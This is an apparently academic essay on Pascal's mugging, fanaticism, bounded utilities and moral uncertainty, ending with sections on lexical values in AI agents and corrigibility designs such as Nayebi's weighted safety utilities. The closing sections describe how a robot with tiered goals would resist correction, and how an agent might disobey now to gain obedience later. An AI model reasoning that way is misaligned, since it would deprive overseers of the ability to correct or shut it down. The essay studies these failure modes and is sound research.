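Eliezer Yudkowsky named a related problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal replies that the more money the mugger promises, the less likely he is to have it. The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver is one in 10 quadrillion, and the money in the wallet is worth one happy day. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected value of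 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal's Wager relies on an infinite reward, but the mugger promises only finite ones, which he can raise. Suppose he promises to save 10³⁰ lives, and our credence that he will is 10⁻²⁰. His promise is then worth 10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people now alive.

One reply is that refusing also has a tiny chance of saving vast numbers, since some other stranger might reward people for keeping their wallets. But this helps only if the two chances cancel almost exactly. If handing over the wallet has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and refusing has a 0.9 × 10⁻²⁰ chance, handing it over still saves a billion more lives in expectation.

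### Capping the utilities

Suppose that n good lives have a utility of n/(n + 10¹⁰), which can never reach 1. When n is small, saving a life adds about 10⁻¹⁰. The 10³⁰ lives that the mugger promises are worth just under 1, so if the probability that he delivers them is about 10⁻²⁰, his offer has an expected utility of about 10⁻²⁰. That is a ten-billionth of the value of saving one life, and promising more lives would barely raise it.

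But someone with this utility function is almost indifferent to further good once there is enough of it. If there are already 10 trillion good lives, saving another adds only about a millionth as much utility as saving the first. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which one person chooses between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the utility of 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to the limit, the person should choose the first gamble, giving up the extra years on heads to avoid one more second of misery on tails.

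As with the strangers' headaches, a cap can also make our choices depend on people we can't affect. With the utility function above, saving 10 billion lives for certain has a utility of 0.5, and a 40% chance of saving 10 trillion has an expected utility of about 0.4, so we would choose the sure thing. But if 10 trillion people have already lived good lives in a distant galaxy, the gamble adds about 200 times as much expected utility as the sure thing, so we would choose the gamble.

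Raising the cap postpones these problems but lets tiny chances of huge gains drive our decisions again. If all possible lives together have the same utility as B lives at the start of the scale, we should never give up one life for a chance smaller than 1/B. A cap worth 10¹⁰ lives easily rules out giving up a life for the mugger's 10⁻²⁰ chance, but a cap worth 10²⁵ lives would let him win.

### Ignoring small chances

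A probability threshold stops the mugger without limiting how much lives matter. The usual version discards every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, so its advice can depend on how finely we divide up the possibilities, as it did with the 10 million pills. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting. It ignores the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range when their combined probability is below the threshold, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome into many slightly different ones then doesn't change the advice.

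The tie-breaking prevents violations of dominance. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the rule without tie-breaking would rank two policies equally even if their only difference were that one also had a one in 20,000 chance of saving a million people. Tail discounting ranks that policy higher, but it still implies that we shouldn't pay even a penny for the extra chance, which is worth 50 lives in expectation.

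Thresholds also violate independence. Suppose one project has a one in 5,000 chance of saving a million people, and another will save ten people for certain. The first saves 200 in expectation, and its chance of success is above the threshold, so we choose it. Now suppose that whichever project we choose will go ahead only if two coins both land heads. The first project's chance falls to one in 20,000, so we ignore it and choose the second. If both coins land heads, we will wish we had chosen the first.

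### Lowering the credence

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the credence instead. Suppose there are 10³⁰ people and only one of them can control what happens to all the others. Without special evidence about yourself, your credence that you are that person should be about 10⁻³⁰. This leverage penalty makes the mugger's promise worth at most about one life in expectation, before we count any other reason to doubt him. If he promises a thousand times as many lives, the credence falls by a factor of a thousand.

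This develops Pascal's own first reply, that bigger promises are harder to believe. But hardly any evidence could overcome the penalty. Suppose the mugger splits the sky open to prove his powers, and there is a one in 10¹² chance that you would see this if he were lying, through a trick or a hallucination. Seeing it then multiplies the odds that he is telling the truth by at most 10¹². That raises a credence of 10⁻³⁰ to at most about 10⁻¹⁸, so you would still have to be almost certain that he was lying.

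The penalty also would not stop you from paying at that point. If your credence that paying will save 10³⁰ lives is 10⁻¹⁸, paying saves 10¹² lives in expectation, so you should pay a man you are almost certain is lying. The penalty cancels the size of the promise, but any evidence for the promise then counts in full.

The penalty also has awkward consequences outside mugging cases. Bostrom once estimated that 10²³ people could live in our local supercluster of galaxies. If our actions now could decide whether they ever exist, we are in the kind of position that the penalty makes incredible, and we would have to distrust even good evidence that we are in it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* bases a new mugging on this sort of possibility, using realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect humanity's future.

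### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas present a paradox that doubting the promise can't resolve, because the odds are stipulated. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, your chance of living past tonight is less than one in 10²¹.

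Each swap looks like an improvement, but the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Any theory must therefore accept one of three things:

- Recklessness: for any sure benefit and any chance, however tiny, that chance of some large enough finite benefit is better. This is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a benefit, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
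- Intransitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof generalizes the devil's offers. If timidity is false, we can always make up for a slight fall in probability by increasing the benefit enough. A finite number of slight falls will take us from certainty to any chance above zero. If betterness is transitive, the last gamble in the series is better than the sure benefit at the start, and so recklessness is true.

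For an expected utility maximizer, fanaticism amounts to having unbounded utilities. Suppose instead that your utilities are bounded, and n years have a utility of n/(n + 100). You would then make five swaps, giving you a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, and refuse a sixth, which would give you a 99.4% chance of a million. Ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000 is much less cautious, because you would make 9,205 swaps and then almost certainly die tonight.

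Beckstead and Thomas have another argument against timidity that doesn't involve giving up a sure thing. Suppose a raffle gives us a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 people. We could redesign the machine to save 10,000, but it would then malfunction 1% of the time and save only 999. That seems clearly better. We could redesign it again to save 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After a thousand redesigns, we would have a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and would otherwise save nobody. A timid theory must sometimes reject a series like this, even though each step risks only one life for an enormous gain.

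One problem with fanaticism is that it lets us construct a generalized St Petersburg game that is better than any of its possible prizes. After playing, you would want to exchange whatever finite prize you had won for another go, yet a second game with the same odds can't be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on modest further assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any guaranteed finite benefit.

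*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) makes the St Petersburg game easier to handle by giving it a hyperreal expected value, log₂(ω), where ω is an infinite number. As with salvation, a 50% chance of playing is then worth half as much as playing for certain. But any ordinary chance of a prize worth ω is better than the game, and this violates continuity. The game is also no less attractive than before, since it is still better than every finite prize.

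### Arguments for and against fanaticism

Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Suppose you would rather save 1,000 people for certain than have a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, however large. Suppose also that if the sure option saved only one person, you would take the gamble for some large enough number. Multiplying the number of lives saved in both options of that second choice by 1,000 would then reverse your preference. Wilkinson finds this absurd, because the thousandth life matters as much as the first.

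If you would still refuse, however small the sure benefit, your preferences must jump somewhere between certainty and one in a million. In that range there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, where any benefit at the higher probability, however small, is at least as good as any benefit at the lower one, however large. Bounded utilities lead to the reversal, and a fixed threshold leads to the jump.

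The reversal is less absurd if utility measures willingness to gamble. Someone can think that every life matters equally and still be more cautious when more lives are at stake. But Wilkinson objects that a cap also makes our choices depend on people they don't affect, as in the example of the distant galaxy. He calls this the Egyptology objection, because we might have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help today.

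A theory might avoid that objection by requiring that adding the same known past to both options never changes which is better, but Wilkinson's last argument targets such theories. Suppose we are unsure how much good there was in the ancient Indus Valley. With the right kind of uncertainty, a long shot can become at least as likely as a safe option to bring the world's total value above any given level, and more likely for some levels. We should then prefer the long shot. Yet if fanaticism is false, we may know that we wouldn't prefer it once we learned how much good there was, whatever the amount. Wilkinson thinks it is irrational to base our preference on this uncertainty when we already know what we would prefer without it.

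Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principles behind these arguments actually conflict with fanaticism. One principle is separability, which says that adding the same distant gamble to two options never changes which is better. Suppose a St Petersburg game decides how many happy people will exist. Call the result w, which may be 2, 4, 8 and so on. Two other gambles, X and Y, depend on w and on one extra coin:

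| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 person, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. W creates one more person at each of these probabilities, so it is better than X, and by the same reasoning better than Y. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one in a distant galaxy, should be better than X here and Y there. But the two combinations always create the same number of people, so if only the number of happy people matters, separability must be false.

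The Indus Valley argument has a similar flaw. It assumes that one option can't be better than another if we know we wouldn't judge it better after learning more. Suppose a fanatic compares two independent St Petersburg games, one of which is better because its prizes are slightly larger. Once she learns the better game's outcome, she will prefer the other game, which is still undecided, whatever the prize was. So anyone who accepts the assumption must reject fanaticism.

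These contradictions arise only for gambles with infinitely many possible results. Russell shows that if we restrict the principles to simpler gambles, they support fanaticism again, at least with some further assumptions. But he asks what reason there could be to accept the restricted principles that isn't also a reason to accept the general ones. Wilkinson argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of an Egyptology argument can be defended against Russell's objections. Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the options. That seems right, so nobody has shown that rationality requires bounded utilities or that it forbids them.

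### Wishful thinking and changes of value

An agent who wants to refuse the mugger can revise a credence or a utility, but she needs a reason other than wanting to refuse. Suppose she lowers her credence in the mugger's promise from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰ because she dislikes what the higher credence implies. She has learned nothing about the mugger, so this is wishful thinking. Judged by her original credence, the change raises her expected squared error by only about 10⁻⁴⁰, but it lowers the promise's expected value from 10¹⁰ lives to 10⁻¹⁰, which changes her decision.

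The leverage penalty is different if she believes the argument for it. We can test whether she does by asking if she would also apply the penalty when nothing depended on the answer, or when she would welcome the news. She should be just as sceptical if the mugger said he had already saved 10³⁰ people and wanted nothing in return. If she applies the penalty only when her money is at risk, she is using it to keep her money.

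Someone can ignore a small chance without holding a false belief. She can keep her credence of 10⁻²⁰ and decide not to act on it. Nicholas Smith defends something like this on practical grounds. People can't calculate with perfect precision, so any rule for them must allow some margin of error, including the rule that we may ignore outcomes with no chance of happening. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore chances below one in 10,000, we may then ignore those below two in 10,000, then three, and eventually all of them. Limited precision also gives us no reason to ignore a chance that someone has already calculated.

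An agent who caps her utilities may be correcting a mistake about them rather than changing them. Utilities measure which gambles she would take, so if she would always have refused the mugger, whatever he promised, she may have been wrong to say that her utilities had no limit. Yudkowsky approached the problem this way, hoping to formalize "whichever internal criterion was telling me I didn't want this to happen". Even then, she need not conclude that additional lives matter less. Russell points out that someone can hold that value is unlimited even though the utilities that guide her gambles are limited.

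But refusing the mugger is weak evidence of a cap, because she would also refuse if she ignored small chances. A better test is to offer her vast benefits at ordinary odds, as in Beckstead and Thomas's coin toss. If she would accept an extra second of misery on tails to get 10⁸⁰ years instead of 10¹⁰ on heads, her utilities aren't close to a limit at 10¹⁰ years. I suspect most people would accept this trade. People are also bad with small chances. Wilkinson cites a study in which many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If someone refuses the mugger for the same sort of reason, she can't learn what she values from her refusal, because it comes from a bad habit.

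Being unsure whether her utilities should have a limit doesn't give her one. Suppose she is 99% confident in a bounded utility function and 1% confident that every life counts equally, and the two views agree about the value of saving one life. The second view alone makes the mugger's promise worth 0.01 × 10¹⁰, or 100 million lives. If evidence lowered her credence in that view to one in a million, it would still contribute 10,000 lives. Beckstead and Thomas show that if people handle moral uncertainty by expected utility, any credence in a fanatical theory can make them fanatical. They add that this may be a reason not to handle it that way. Some philosophers would instead follow whichever theory they think most likely.

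The Pascal of Bostrom's dialogue can't claim to have discovered that his utilities are capped, because he says he considers 2,000 happy days twice as good as 1,000, and he acts on it. If he took a pill that capped his utilities before meeting the mugger, he would keep his wallet and lose 99 expected happy days by his present utilities. Telling people about the pill would make things worse for him, since muggers would stop making him such offers. If he comes to prefer keeping the wallet anyway, his values have changed, and he had no reason to change them by his old ones.

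## Whether infinite and lexical values stay stable under learning and self-change

Suppose a doctor is almost sure that she should tell a dying patient a comforting lie. But she has one-in-a-million credence in a moral theory that puts lying in a higher tier, so that no amount of comfort could justify it. If she averages over moral theories, as she did when she was unsure how much discomfort mattered, the theory she almost entirely rejects will determine what she does.

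### How an unlikely theory takes over

Her ordinary view assigns the lie a utility of (0, 10) and the truth (0, 0), so nothing is at stake in the top tier. The absolutist theory assigns the lie (−1, 0) and the truth (0, 0). Weighted by her credence in each theory, the lie's average utility is about (−0.000001, 10), which ranks below (0, 0), so she has to tell the truth.

As with Pascal's Wager, ordinary evidence doesn't stop the theory from determining her choice. If she consults a hundred wise colleagues and each answer halves the odds that the theory is right, her credence in it falls below 10⁻³⁶, but the first entry for the lie is still negative.

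MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a form of averaging as the default way to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that averaging lets high-stakes theories dominate, even when all the stakes are finite. In one example, a moderate theory gives two acts scores of 10 and 5, and a fanatical theory gives them 5 and 1,000,000. An agent with a credence of 0.00001 in the fanatical theory gets averages of about 10 and 15, so she chooses the second act.

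With finite stakes, the second act is better only if her credence in the fanatical theory is above 0.000005, so evidence three times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true would change her decision. If the million were in a higher tier, no such evidence would change it.

According to Baker, MacAskill and colleagues reply that whatever best solves fanaticism about ordinary facts will probably solve it for moral theories too. One candidate is to cap the scores before averaging. With a cap of 100, the two acts in the example score about 9.97 and 5, so the act favored by the moderate theory scores higher. But if the agent is unsure whether to use a cap and averages over both methods, the uncapped method can determine the result, as the unbounded view did with Pascal's mugger. To prevent this, she would have to say that there is no further rule for choosing between methods.

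### Normalising, voting and refusing credence

Another way out is to rescale, or normalise, the theories so that each has the same range. In another of Baker's examples, an agent has a credence of 1/3 in a Kantian theory on which telling the truth is worth 10 and lying is worth −100, and a credence of 2/3 in a utilitarian theory on which telling the truth is worth 1 and lying is worth 2. Without rescaling, telling the truth has an expected value of 4 and lying has one of −32. If each theory's best option is rescaled to 1 and its worst to 0, lying comes out ahead, with 2/3 against 1/3. Baker rejects normalisation because it makes the agent insensitive to stakes, in this case by removing the difference between the 110 points at stake in the Kantian theory and the single point at stake in the utilitarian one.

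Rescaling can also make the choice depend on options that neither theory ranks first. Suppose one theory, with credence 0.6, gives A 10 and B 0, and another, with credence 0.4, gives A 0 and B 10. After rescaling, A has the higher expected score, 0.6 to 0.4. Now add an option C that scores −90 on the first theory and 0 on the second. The first theory's rescaled scores for A and B become 1 and 0.9, and B now has the higher expected score, 0.94 to 0.6. We could avoid this by rescaling over every conceivable option, but a theory with unbounded or lexical values has no finite range to rescale.

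Voting weights each theory's vote by the agent's credence in it. MacAskill and colleagues develop this analogy with elections for theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. The absolutist theory would then lose by 999,999 to one. But simple voting ignores stakes too, and it can produce circular preferences. If three equally likely theories rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the vote.

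Finally, the agent could give zero credence to theories with a higher tier. Baker reports that MacAskill and colleagues consider this overconfident, since Kant and Anscombe held such theories. The assignment would also be permanent, because conditionalizing can't raise a credence of zero, so the doctor could never learn that lying was absolutely wrong, even if it were.

A milder version lets her keep some credence in a theory but leave it out of the average if she knows it is false. Baker doubts that we know enough for this to work. Any theory has amplified versions that give the same verdicts for the same reasons but multiply all the stakes. The usual ways of comparing moral theories don't distinguish these versions, so it is hard to see how she could know that all the extreme ones are false.

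Refusing to give a theory any credence is the most stable of these options, but it seems the worst, because it makes a mistake about values impossible to correct. Voting at least lets a theory gain influence as evidence for it grows.

### Mistakes about the odds

Even if the doctor is certain of her values, she can be wrong about the chances of survival. Suppose she is choosing between two drugs and gives survival a finite weight of w points. Let e be the size of her error about the difference between the two drugs' chances. She picks the drug with the higher estimated total, so the other drug's true total can be higher by at most w × e points.

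Say w is 10,000. A gentle drug gives a 99% chance of survival. A painful one gives 98.99%, but she thinks it gives 99.01%. Her error is 0.0002, so she can lose at most 2 points from it. She thinks the painful drug's higher chance of survival is worth 1 point, so she prescribes it only if the pain reduces comfort by less than 1 point. If she prescribes it, she actually loses 1 point in survival and less than 1 in comfort.

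With survival in a strict top tier, she prescribes the painful drug whether the pain subtracts half a point or 50 million. Her error lowers the patient's chance of survival, which matters most to her, by at most 0.0002 under either system, but it can cause an unlimited loss of comfort. If both drugs actually give exactly a 99% chance of survival, the pain gains her patient nothing, so by her own lexical values the whole loss is in comfort. An error of one in a billion would be enough to cause it.

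Learning can therefore make a lexical agent's choices erratic. Every time new data reverse the drugs' estimated order for survival, she has to switch, however much comfort she loses. With a finite weight, she switches only when the order of the drugs' total scores reverses. But a larger weight brings her closer to the lexical case. If w were a billion, she could lose 200,000 points from the same error.

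Designers can allow some tolerance, as Wray and colleagues did in the algorithm mentioned earlier, but this only moves the jump. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, comfort determines the choice when the estimated gap in survival is 0.099 points and has no effect when it is 0.101.

A practical drawback of finite weights is that someone has to choose them, and the limit of w × e doesn't help if the chosen w is wrong. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains agents from recorded data in phases, for example first to avoid crashes, then to control speed and finally to earn reward. In its experiments, an agent trained on a weighted sum needed its weights carefully tuned for each task.

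### What a lexical agent would change about itself

According to the goal-preservation argument, an agent judges any change to its utilities by the utilities it has now. Suppose a robot with two tiers of utility expects (s, t) if it stays as it is, where s is the top tier. A proposed change would make it willing to accept a small extra risk r to the top good for a gain g in the lower tier. With the change, it expects (s − r, t + g), which ranks below (s, t) however large g is, so it refuses. If it instead gave the top good a finite weight of 10,000 and r were 0.001, it would accept the change for any gain above 10 points.

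The robot treats its lower tier differently, and its values there are safe only if keeping them does not reduce its chance of the top-tier good at all. Suppose that caring about comfort distracts it a little, and that no longer caring would raise that chance by one in a billion. By its present utilities, the change is worth (s + 0.000000001, t − g), where g is now the loss of comfort. This beats (s, t) for any g, so the robot stops caring about comfort. It would even come to hate comfort if offered the same tiny improvement for doing so.

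Both results assume that the robot uses its present utilities, foresees how a change would affect what it does, and compares expected lists. The first result also assumes that nobody rewards the change with something in the top tier. If a kidnapper offers to cut the risk of disaster from 5% to 2% in return for the robot agreeing to care less about disaster, the robot should agree, for the same reason that Gandhi might take the pill to save hostages. The robot acts to protect the good in its top tier, so it keeps that good there only as long as doing so helps protect it.

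A mistake in the top tier is therefore hard to correct. If the robot expects that being corrected would make its current top-tier good even slightly less likely, it will resist, and no lower-tier benefit can outweigh that loss.

### Putting obedience in the top tier

One response is to make accepting correction a top priority. AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it is willing to let its creator modify its preferences (*Corrigibility and the Frontiers of AI Alignment*, 2026). In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give obeying a shutdown instruction lexical priority over the agent's task. They argue that the gap in value between the two must be infinite to ensure that evading shutdown is never permissible. But if such an agent compared options by their lists of expected utilities, it would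 also neglect its task for the slightest increase in the chance of obeying.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks five separate utilities with safety first. The agent can wait for a human's approval, act without it, or switch itself off. The ranges below follow Nayebi's design, but the weights and the limit of 10 on the task are invented:

| Utility | Range | Weight |
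|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | −1 or 1 | 4,000 |
| Keeping the off switch usable | −1 to 0 | 3,000 |
| Telling the truth | −1 or 1 | 2,300 |
| Avoiding side effects | −1 to 0 | 2,200 |
| Doing the task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

Nayebi calls this ordering lexicographic, but the agent actually maximizes a weighted sum. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights in order, they must decrease and satisfy three conditions:

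α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here B is the limit on the task utility, and c is the size of the smallest possible penalty for side effects. The weights in the table meet the conditions if c is 0.1. Waiting would score at least 1,180 points higher than acting without approval, even if waiting came with a lie, the worst side effects and the worst task result.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for approval, leave the switch usable, tell the truth and minimise side effects. The agent pursues its task only within those limits. This policy is best whatever the human does, but it doesn't guarantee a good result, since a careless overseer could approve something harmful. To show that people benefit, Nayebi also assumes that the overseer shuts the agent down whenever that has the higher expected utility, and that shutting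 it down at the start would do no harm on average.

### Errors and later rounds

Nayebi also allows for errors in learning and planning. The chance that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes avoidable side effects is at most

(planning error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

The model error is the largest mistake in the agent's estimate of its weighted sum. The Δs are the margins by which waiting, honesty and caution win. With the weights above, they are 1,180, 2,380 and 200.

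Accurate estimates of the safety utilities matter more here than larger weights, because larger weights widen the margins but also magnify errors in those estimates. Suppose the agent plans perfectly, but its estimate of the utility of waiting is off by 0.001. The weighted sum is then off by 4, and the limit on the chance of failure is about 10%. Multiplying the four safety weights by ten only lowers the limit to about 9%.

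Over many rounds, disobeying now might lead to more obedience later. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a point in the next round counts as γ points now. Before weighting, disobeying loses 2 points of the first utility now but could gain up to 2 in every later round, for a discounted total of up to 2γ/(1 − γ). This maximum is at least 2 if γ is one half or more. Raising the weight doesn't prevent this, because it multiplies the loss and the gain equally. A strict tier wouldn't prevent it either, because present and future obedience would be in the same tier.

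For this reason, Nayebi's multi-round proof can't rely on larger weights alone when γ is one half or more, and the condition on side effects requires γ to be below one third at best. For more patient agents, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* relies on clipping the rewards. Clipping only the task reward wouldn't be enough, because the safety utilities cause the problem even when the task is worth nothing.

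The design also discourages the agent from changing its own values or getting people to change them. The penalty compares what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it shouldn't make the agent resist a correction that people would have made anyway. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found that agents with a different design similarly gain an incentive to protect key parts of the safety layer that makes them correctable. Neither design is safe from every outside attack. Nayebi assumes that the values stay intact, and proves that no program can determine, for every agent that someone might have tampered with, whether it will ever misbehave.

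### Whether large weights can replace tiers

A finite weight on the top tier can replace strict priority if the lower-tier stakes never exceed some limit, L, and any two options that differ in the top tier differ by at least some fixed amount, d. Any weight above L/d then ensures that the top tier takes priority. Nayebi's design meets both conditions because the task utility is bounded and the agent either waits or doesn't. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi pointed out that an unrestricted task reward could outweigh any finite penalty.

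The second condition usually fails when the top-tier good is uncertain, because two acts' chances of securing it can differ by any amount. With a weight of 4,000 and at most 20 points at stake in the lower tier, the lower tier can determine which act is better whenever their chances differ by less than 0.005. Someone who really has lexical values would object to this. But it also limits the harm from small errors in estimating those chances, which seems a good reason for an agent that has to estimate them to prefer the finite weight.

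If the utilities in the lower tier have no limit, we can compress them into a bounded range. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses a compressing function so that permission takes precedence over whatever else the agent values. Compression preserves the order of the permitted outcomes but, like any cap on utilities, can change which gambles the agent takes among them.
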